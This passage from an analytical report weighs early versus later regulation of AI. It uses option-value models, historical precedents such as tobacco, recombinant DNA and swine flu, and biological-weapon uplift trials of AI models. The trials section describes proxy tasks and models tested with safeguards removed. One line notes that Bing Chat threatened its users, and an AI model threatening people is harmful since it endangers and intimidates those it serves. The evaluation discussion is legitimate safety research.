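The main objection is that precautions create risks of their own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing", because it forbids regulation and inaction alike. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. The strong form forbids releasing the model, since criminals could use it to attack hospitals, but also forbids banning it, since the hospitals' engineers may not find the flaws in time without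 it.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so the harm a new technology might do seems worse than the harm it might prevent. They also worry most about hazards that come easily to mind. Heat waves get little public attention, while the dangers of air travel get a lot.

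Sunstein's argument is a strong objection to the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle but a weak one to the Rio version, which calls only for cost-effective measures. He accepts that a government need not be certain of harm before it regulates, and that spending money to prevent an unlikely disaster can make sense. But his argument does mean that a government has to compare the risks of restricting a technology with the risks of releasing it. Option value helps with that comparison when one of the two choices is easier to reverse.

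### A worked example

Suppose that a new AI model has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, and that there are two periods of perhaps a year each. A harmful model causes society a loss of 60 in each period that people use it. Restricting the model causes a loss of 10 a period in forgone benefits, whether or not it is harmful. A harmless model in use causes no loss. The government gives both periods equal weight and wants to minimise the expected loss. These numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

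| Case | Release at once | Restrict first |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The government can withdraw the model, and the truth appears after one period | 10% × 60 + 10% × 10 = 7 | 10 + 10% × 10 = 11 |
| (b) Nobody can withdraw the model, and the truth appears after one period | 10% × (60 + 60) = 12 | 10 + 10% × 10 = 11 |
| (c) Nobody can withdraw the model, and the truth appears only through use | 10% × (60 + 60) = 12 | 10 + 10% × 60 = 16 |

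In case (a), the government should release the model. Releasing it risks one period of harm, at an expected cost of 6. If the model turns out to be harmful, the government restricts it in the second period, which adds an expected cost of 1. Restricting it first has a guaranteed cost of 10 in the first period and the same expected cost of 1 in the second.

In case (b), a harmful model does damage in both periods because nobody can withdraw it. That raises the expected cost of release to 12, which is 1 more than the cost of restricting first, so restricting first becomes the better choice. A government that did not take into account that it would learn the truth would wrongly release the model at once. It would expect to restrict the model for one period at a cost of 10 and then release it at an expected cost of 6, for a total of 16, compared with 12 for immediate release. Learning reduces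 the cost of restricting first from 16 to 11, and the difference of 5 is the quasi-option value, as Fisher and Hanemann define it.

In case (c), the government learns nothing from restricting the model. The chance of harm is still 10 per cent when the second period begins, so the best choice then is to release the model, at an expected cost of 6. The delay has added a cost of 10 without improving the decision. Immediate release is therefore better, even though nobody can undo it.

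Now add a fourth case, (d), which is the same as (b) except that the government can test the model before release for a cost of 3. If the test is perfect, the government restricts the model for both periods when it is harmful and releases it when it is not:

3 + 10% × 20 = 5

Suppose instead that the test misses a share m of harmful models. Each missed model does 120 of harm over the two periods, while each one the test catches costs 20 in restrictions:

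3 + 10% × [m × 120 + (1 − m) × 20] = 5 + 10m

Restricting first costs 11, and testing costs less than that if the test misses fewer than 60 per cent of harmful models. With a test that misses half of them, the total is 10. In case (c), where the best alternative is release at a cost of 12, testing costs less if the miss rate is below 70 per cent. Even a mediocre test can be worth having when it is cheap and the harm is large, though researchers are still trying to measure the error rates of real tests of AI models.

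The example leaves out false alarms. Suppose the test also flags a share f of harmless models, and the government restricts each of them for one period, until it learns that the model is harmless. That adds 90% × f × 10, or 9f, to the expected loss. With a test that misses 30 per cent of harmful models and flags 30 per cent of harmless ones, the total is 5 + 3 + 2.7 = 10.7, which is hardly better than restricting everything. If only use can reveal that a model is harmless, the government will not discover its mistake after one period, and the loss from false alarms doubles.

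The example also assumes that the government lifts its restriction as soon as it learns that the model is harmless, but legislatures may be slower. If there is a chance r that the restriction stays in force anyway, the expected loss from restricting first in case (b) is 11 + 9r, because 90 per cent of models are harmless and keeping one restricted loses a further 10 in benefits. Restricting first is therefore the worse choice if r exceeds one in nine. Defenders of early restrictions need a credible way to end them, such as an expiry date.

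A country that restricts its own developers may lose the 10 in benefits and still face the 12 of expected harm if a foreign company releases an equally dangerous model. The likelihood of this depends on how far behind foreign developers are and whether their governments adopt similar rules.

The 10 per cent estimate is also open to dispute, and a government may have no reliable figure at all, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. In case (b), restriction is better than release only if the chance of harm is above about 9.1 per cent. Two regulators who put the chance at 9 and 10 per cent should therefore make opposite decisions. The case for testing depends much less on the estimate. A perfect test that costs 3 is the best choice for any chance of harm between 3 and 70 per cent, so regulators who disagree widely about the danger can still agree to test.

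### Learning about AI by using it

Economists who write about AI disagree over the difference between cases (b) and (c). Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the best speed of adoption depends on how a government learns about the harms. He was responding partly to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems.

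His model also has two periods. In each one a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everyone who could). Full adoption brings a benefit b, and if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner begins with a probability p that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals x, the level of adoption. Full adoption is certain to reveal the harm, half adoption reveals it half the time, and with no adoption the planner learns nothing. If no harm appears, the planner lowers the probability to:

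p(1 − x) / [p(1 − x) + 1 − p]

With p at 10 per cent and half adoption, for example, a quiet first period brings the probability down to about 5.3 per cent.

Suppose first that society can give AI up again. Full adoption for one period then brings an expected b − pd, plus the benefit b in the second period if AI proves harmless. If δ is the weight the planner gives to the second period, adoption is worth trying when b − pd + δ(1 − p)b is positive, which means:

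p < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the preceding step of the proof gives a plus.) The example fits this model with b = 10, d = 60 and δ = 1. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 16.7 per cent. With learning, the limit rises to 28.6 per cent. A planner who puts the chance at 25 per cent expects AI to do more harm than good in the first period, but should adopt it anyway to learn whether it is harmful.

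If adoption is irreversible, the planner may do best to adopt AI only partly. At a 10 per cent chance of harm, the best level of first-period adoption is 90 per cent, which lowers the expected cost only from 12 to 11.95. At 15 per cent, the best level is about 57 per cent, and the expected cost is 16.6, compared with 18 for full adoption and 19 for none. A limited release becomes more useful as the chance of harm grows, but a developer can arrange one only for a closed model.

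Gans compares this "learning by doing" with "lab learning", in which the planner gets evidence of harm without adopting AI. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the case for adopting AI in the first period, compared with no learning. An optimist is a planner who expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
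|---|---|---|
| By doing | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists faster |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

Very pessimistic planners are an exception in the top right cell, because no trial result they could expect would persuade them to adopt AI.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, which published the paper, goes further than the paper does. It claims there is "no reason to delay" if people can discover harms only in the real world. That holds when adoption is reversible, but the paper finds that an optimist facing an irreversible choice should slow down.

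Most real cases fall between the two kinds of learning. Suppose, in the example, that if a restricted model is harmful, researchers who study it for one period have a chance s of finding out. The expected loss from restricting first is then 16 − 5s, which is 11 when s is 1, as in case (b), and 16 when s is 0, as in case (c). Restricting first is better than an irreversible release only if s is above 0.8. On these numbers, a promise to do some research during a pause does not justify the pause unless the research is very likely to find any danger.

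Gans thinks laboratory research will often fall short because it can identify the direct effects of AI but not how people and institutions adapt to it. In schools, for example, AI may discourage students from studying by making their work harder to assess, but over a longer period it may also tutor them individually. An experiment that ends after a few weeks might detect the first effect and miss the second. The same problem applies to misinformation and the replacement of workers. It applies much less to whether a model can give useful instructions for making a pathogen, which researchers can study before release. A government might therefore have good reason both to require tests for biological risks before release and to let people use a model to learn how it affects schools.

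Gans also considers spending on defences that reduce the damage AI could do. He suggests, for example, a digital library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, so that people could later recognise AI-generated forgeries. Such defences make learning by doing less valuable when adoption is reversible, since there is less damage to discover and avoid. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience, because a well-defended society has less need to know in advance which AI systems are dangerous.

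### How quickly to adopt a transformative technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) reaches a more cautious conclusion. In its model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, each sector that has adopted the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of these sectors cannot switch back.

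The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns simply by waiting. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) while no disaster occurs. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the current probability of disaster, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the damage that would follow. Since the probability falls over time while the gains grow, the sectors with the least potential for damage should adopt first and the others later. Adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

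To illustrate how slow adoption could be, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial probability of disaster at 20 per cent, with an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. On these assumptions, the probability of disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, the last sector should adopt it after about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. By contrast, ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch.

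The surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly depends on how the model values future damage. If a sector cannot switch back, the damage lasts forever and grows with the technology. The model calculates the total by dividing the initial damage by the gap between the discount rate, which is 4 per cent, and the technology's growth rate. The gap is 1.4 percentage points in the slower case and only 0.2 in the faster one, so the same initial damage leads to a total seven times as large in the faster case. If people could eventually repair the damage, they would have much less reason to wait. For sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth instead justifies faster adoption. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

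The 20 per cent figure is no more reliable than other estimates of the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman took a median of about 10 per cent for existential risk from a survey of AI experts and doubled it to allow for lesser disasters. They acknowledge a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the values that determine the best path. The model therefore supports gradual adoption where the potential damage is large and lasting, but it doesn't establish whether a government should take five years or fifty.

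Gans disputes their assumption about learning. They defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without adopting it widely, but they accept that early adoption might help people learn, in which case it could make sense to try the technology in a few sectors. The two models therefore differ less in their logic than in their factual assumptions about how much anyone can find out about AI's harms before it is in wide use.

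Acemoglu and Lensman's other main result, which does not depend on how society learns, is that companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they may cause. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, disinformation made with AI could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to use the technology when they should be among the last. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems, while a single tax on all sectors could slow adoption but not change the order.

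Making companies pay for harm after it occurs is another way to change their incentives. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that such liability works better than advance restrictions in many situations. Acemoglu and Lensman doubt that a government could credibly promise to tax companies after a disaster, since by then the tax would no longer change which technology they use. Liability is also a weak deterrent if the harm would be more than the company could pay for.

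Setting a separate tax for each sector requires detailed knowledge of the damage AI could do there, which governments do not have. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose a simpler rule, called a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with little potential for harm may use the technology freely, while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date, by which time society will know more. They prove that, in their model, some sandbox is always better than no regulation. A government needs only a rough idea of which uses are most dangerous to write one, and Acemoglu and Lensman cite the EU AI Act's list of "high-risk" uses as a precedent. But the sandbox treats each sector as a single unit, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies: the same sector can contain both dangerous and trivial uses of AI.

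## What earlier technologies show

The economic models leave some factual questions open, such as how long governments take to respond to a warning and whether they lift a restriction once the danger proves small. The history of earlier technologies helps answer them, but writers on both sides choose cases whose outcomes they already know, such as tobacco for supporters of early rules and needless scares for opponents.

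### Tobacco and fossil fuels

In the 1950s several studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52 per cent higher death rate. That year cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, although research they funded privately confirmed the danger. One executive explained, "Doubt is our product." According to the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, the companies also supported organisations that would call for more studies.

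The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. A year later, a doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", testimony that Casper and colleagues compare with recent statements about AI. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this mild wording and against a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. Lawsuits later exposed the companies' deception, and in 1998 the four largest agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

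Twelve years passed between the American Cancer Society's study and the label. That delay is a strong argument against letting an industry decide when the evidence is good enough, but a weaker one for acting before there is evidence, because Congress had plenty by 1964. The companies could keep asking for more evidence partly because nobody had said in advance how much would be enough. An if-then commitment would have made that harder. A duty to disclose might have changed less, since independent researchers had already published the main finding. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency is not sufficient and want independent experts to check companies' claims.

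The fossil-fuel case is closer to the dispute over frontier AI, because it concerned harm that scientists had predicted but not yet observed. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's own scientists later forecast global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues. In 1980 the Institute published a booklet that played down the risk, six months after an engineer had told its private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". As late as 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action".

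The Stern Review, which the British government commissioned, later estimated that unchecked climate change would cost 5 to 20 per cent of GDP a year, compared with about 1 per cent for cutting emissions. Those figures depend heavily on how much weight the review gave to future generations, but the delay in cutting emissions was probably very expensive.

Climate scientists had a physical theory of why carbon dioxide warms the planet, and they could check their models against measured temperatures. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. The climate case therefore supports acting on a forecast of unobserved harm when the forecast rests on more than opinion.

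AI companies have also been more open than the tobacco and oil companies were, at least about some dangers. In April 2025 OpenAI publicly warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute the older industries' motives to AI developers. But a company can publicise one danger and keep quiet about another, and Microsoft never explained why Bing Chat threatened its users.

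### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. They could then insert it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop the experiments that seemed most dangerous. No law required them to stop, but all of them did, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

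About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. Donald Fredrickson soon afterwards became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. He later wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) that the experiments the scientists feared were the ones that would eventually have to provide the answers. This resembles case (c) in the worked example, where the truth can be learned only through use.

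The scientists avoided the problem by containing the experiments. With only four or five votes against, they agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they suspected were more dangerous. NIH turned the agreement into detailed rules in June 1976. At the strictest level, researchers worked behind airlocks, wore protective clothing and showered before leaving. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Like the exploratory wells in Fisher and Hanemann's oil example, contained experiments let people learn from a risky activity by doing only a little of it.

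Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* says that NIH's rules needed revision within six months. Molecular biologists had written them without enough help from experts on infection, who knew that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic. But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules. The first revision took effect in January 1979, thirty months after the original, following public hearings, environmental reviews and two lawsuits.

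The 1979 version did contain such a procedure, and NIH then relaxed the rules quickly. It loosened the requirements twice in 1980 and again in July 1981, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). The third change exempted work with the usual laboratory strain, which about 80 per cent of studies used. In 1982 NIH rejected a proposal to make the rules voluntary and kept them binding on the institutions it funded.

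In the worked example, restricting first loses its advantage if the restriction is too likely to outlast the need for it. Many of the requirements in the DNA rules did outlast the need for them, but only by a few years. Fredrickson calls the period an "unprecedented curtailment of experimentation in biology", but he gives no figure for the research lost. The delay might have been longer if Congress had written the rules. Members introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, including proposals to halt all such research until the risks had been assessed. None passed, so NIH could loosen its requirements without asking Congress to amend a statute.

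Berg later suggested that the early caution helped the technology succeed by reassuring the public. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause. The case is also easier than AI. NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules, whereas rival private companies build most frontier models. Laboratories can also contain bacteria while studying them, but developers cannot contain a model once they have published its weights.

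### Counting late lessons and false alarms

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has made the largest attempt to learn from such cases together. Its 2001 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* covers fourteen hazards. Doctors reported the first radiation injuries in 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos came in 1898, and scientists warned about CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, in 1974. The agency attributes delays in acting on such warnings partly to the fact that prevention has immediate costs for identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing come later and are spread more widely. The second recommendation in its *Twelve late lessons* is long-term monitoring and research into early warnings, which people who want to study AI before regulating it could also support.

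In all fourteen cases, people ignored a warning that proved right. The cases show that warnings often come before disasters, but a government needs to know what share of warnings prove right. Suppose scientists issue 100 warnings, ten prove right, and no disaster occurs without a warning. Someone who studies only the ten disasters will find an ignored warning every time, although 90 per cent of the warnings were wrong.

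The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap, and its 2013 volume includes a study of false alarms. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and found only four false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67 per cent) that the suspected risk did not exist.

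| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the supposed risk | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
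| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the results in the journal article *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* and concluded that worries about false alarms were not a reasonable argument against precaution.

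That conclusion is too strong. Four is the minimum number of false alarms, because 32 cases remained undecided. If none of those risks turned out to exist, the total would be 36, or 41 per cent. The review also sets a demanding standard for proof of safety and, according to Cox (2007) in *Regulatory False Positives*, a lax one for proof of danger. Cox objects that it labels many uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. In one example, the review treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin, a toxic chemical, was real.

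A larger problem is that the definition leaves out rules that were excessive even though the risk was real. A 1996 US government assessment found that acid rain had damaged some sensitive mountain forests but that most forests showed no known harm. Hansen and Tickner reasonably count acid rain as a real risk, but that doesn't show whether the benefits of the controls exceeded their cost. Few of the 88 cases concern delays in approving a useful product, so the review is a poor guide to the harm such delays cause.

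The publisher also had a position in the dispute. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter of the same volume, attributes opposition to precaution to "vested interests" and to scientists who wait for very strong evidence. The sample has the opposite bias, since most of it came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation, who presumably chose the best examples they could find. The failure of so many of their examples is some evidence for precaution, but neither those examples nor the agency's fourteen disasters are a fair sample of warnings.

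### What the false alarms cost

In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918 and 1919, which had killed at least 40 million people. In March President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The government vaccinated about 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million.

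Even so, the decision may have been reasonable, since a precaution can be sensible when it is taken and still turn out to be unnecessary. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. Ignoring inflation, a programme costing $225 million would have paid for itself if it had a 6 per cent chance of preventing another pandemic like that one. Hansen and Tickner also doubt that the decision was a mistake given what scientists knew at the time.

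One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until a clearer sign of a pandemic appeared. This was in effect an if-then commitment, and it would have spared people the side effects. But such a commitment works only if people can respond faster than the danger grows, and officials thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once the virus was spreading. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the major outbreaks began.

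Food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, is a better example of a costly restriction. In 1968 the US Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon after studies found harm in animals that ate irradiated food. It approved no further uses until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating 10 per cent of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year and that the benefits would be 2.2 to 2.8 times the costs. But earlier approval might not have produced those savings, because many consumers did not want to buy irradiated food.

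Critics of regulation often mention nuclear power, since the United States largely stopped ordering new reactors after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Hansen and Tickner reply that the decline had started earlier. Electricity companies ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and 1978, as inflation raised the cost of borrowing and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. This is good evidence against blaming the accident alone, but they do not estimate how much safety rules added to the cost of building reactors, so they do not settle whether the rules were too burdensome.

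A regulator can sometimes reduce a danger without a ban. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. In 1978 the US government required meat producers to use less nitrite, instead of banning it, and to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within about twenty years the nitrite left in cured meat had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism. The rule is a practical answer to Sunstein's objection that every precaution creates its own risks, but officials could devise it only because chemists understood the reaction.

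### How early choices persist

The internet's designers built it for a small group of users who trusted one another. By 1976 researchers were warning that the complexity of most operating systems made them very hard to secure. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program intended to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and infected 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained as the internet grew into a commercial network with far more users and companies. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that by then the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

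This is the kind of high cost of control that Collingridge described, but it came from a technical design, not a law. The open design also helped the internet grow, so a stricter one would have had drawbacks too. Bommasani and colleagues leave the size of the damage unclear. They put it at "millions of dollars annually" but also cite consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

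Rules can stay in force for a long time and still be revised. Building codes have long specified details such as the height of a step, which in California may be at most 7.5 inches, and officials update them as engineers learn more about fires and earthquakes. US regulators re-evaluate approved pesticides in light of new science, and they can grant conditional approvals or emergency exemptions. In both cases an agency has a continuing duty to revise the rules, a duty the original DNA guidelines did not include.

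Seat belts took longer to win acceptance. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars in 1968, after opposition from car makers. In 1984, 65 per cent of Americans still opposed mandatory seat belt laws. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that belts have since saved more than 8,900 lives a year, and argue from this case that safety rules need not hold back a technology. But a seat belt leaves the car just as useful for travel, whereas a ban on publishing model weights would take away some of what makes open-weight models useful, so the ban would need a larger benefit to justify it.

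### Selection and speed

Bommasani and colleagues say they looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a sensible way to learn how early rules can help, but it can't show how often they do. Similarly, Casado's list of failed predictions about AI can't show how often such predictions fail. A fairer test would follow every warning that scientists published in a given year to its outcome, including those since forgotten.

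Even a perfect sample would come from technologies that changed more slowly than AI. The original DNA rules stayed in force for thirty months. In that time, at the pace the UN's scientific panel cites, the software tasks AI can complete would grow to between about 20 and 180 times their initial length. A rule that named a particular level of skill would need revision much sooner than the DNA rules did.

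Some of the evidence about AI also arrives faster. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, whereas testers can begin measuring a new model's abilities the day they get access. Quick testing helps much less with the gradual social effects that concern Gans, because developers may replace a model several times before researchers finish studying those effects.

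## Experiments on whether models help people do harm

Most uplift trials so far have concerned biological weapons, which AI companies and governments count among the gravest risks of misuse.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the users they are worried about, often novices in biology, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use an AI model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. If people chose their own group, the most skilled might pick the model, and researchers couldn't separate the model's effect from the participants' skill. The control group gets the internet because an attacker would have it. Without internet access in the control group, researchers would credit the model with information that a search engine could have found.

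Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them a safe proxy task. In some trials volunteers write a plan, which experts grade, and in others they do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. The researchers decide beforehand what counts as success and try to keep graders from knowing which volunteers had access to the model. They often switch off the model's safeguards, since a determined attacker might get around them.

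Every proxy for the ability to do harm is incomplete. A plan that a grader rates highly can still fail in practice, and a laboratory exercise supplies equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

### The first trials

In early 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a trial in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using a model from mid-2023. Graders found no significant difference in viability between the two groups' plans. The p-value was 0.64, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a result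 statistically significant only when that figure is below 5 per cent.

At about the same time, OpenAI ran a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the gain as at most mild and not significant.

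Some researchers found these results reassuring. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which Casper, Kapoor and Bommasani helped to write, concluded that popular concerns about AI and biological risk were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". This described the evidence fairly, but the evidence was thin. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey argued that newer models could already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. They based this on examples of the models' guidance, which can show what a model supplies but not how much more it helps than a search engine.

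### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that 5 per cent of novices can complete a task with the internet alone and that a model doubles this to 10 per cent. If many people attempted the task, that would be a serious change. The number of people needed in each group to detect it is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with the model. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 sets the statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 per cent. With rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people in each group.

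| True rise in success | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 5% to 15% | about 140 |
| 5% to 20% | about 70 |
| 5% to 30% | about 30 |

A trial with ten people in each group has almost no chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 5 to 10 per cent. Each group will most likely produce one success or none. Even if nobody in the control group succeeds, five of the ten people with the model would have to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

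Trials of written plans can use fewer people because a mark out of ten carries more information than a pass or a fail. But a plan whose mark rises from two to four may be no closer to working, so grading gives researchers a more precise measure of something further removed from the harm.

### The developers' trials

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, credited only Anthropic with running a human uplift trial. It did not count OpenAI's 2024 study. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with the smaller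 Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard. Groups that small can't establish the size of an effect, but Anthropic only wanted to know whether it could still rule out the danger.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much bigger trial of a model before its release, with 527 people who had a little scientific training. The participants were split among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. In each field, one group planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

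They also set a standard for "material uplift" in advance. The gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological scenario met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat of the test the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

Setting standards in advance stops a company from explaining away an awkward result, but this standard was demanding. Gupta and colleagues required both comparisons to pass, which lowered the risk of a false alarm but raised the risk of missing a real danger, and each group had only 35 to 49 people. In the chemical scenario, the model's help with the non-scientific parts of revised plans came close to the threshold, but the official finding was still "no". Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses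 about what would have worked.

### The laboratory trial of novices

The largest test of hands-on laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked without instruction on tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

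Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.79. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 per cent of novices succeed with the internet alone, the result is consistent with a model changing that rate to anywhere from 1.6 to 17 per cent.

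Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. The group with models succeeded more often in four of the five individual tasks. In growing human cells, 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 80 per cent with models and 62.5 per cent without. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with models than without. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

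The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, a gap that 150 people would have been enough to detect. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

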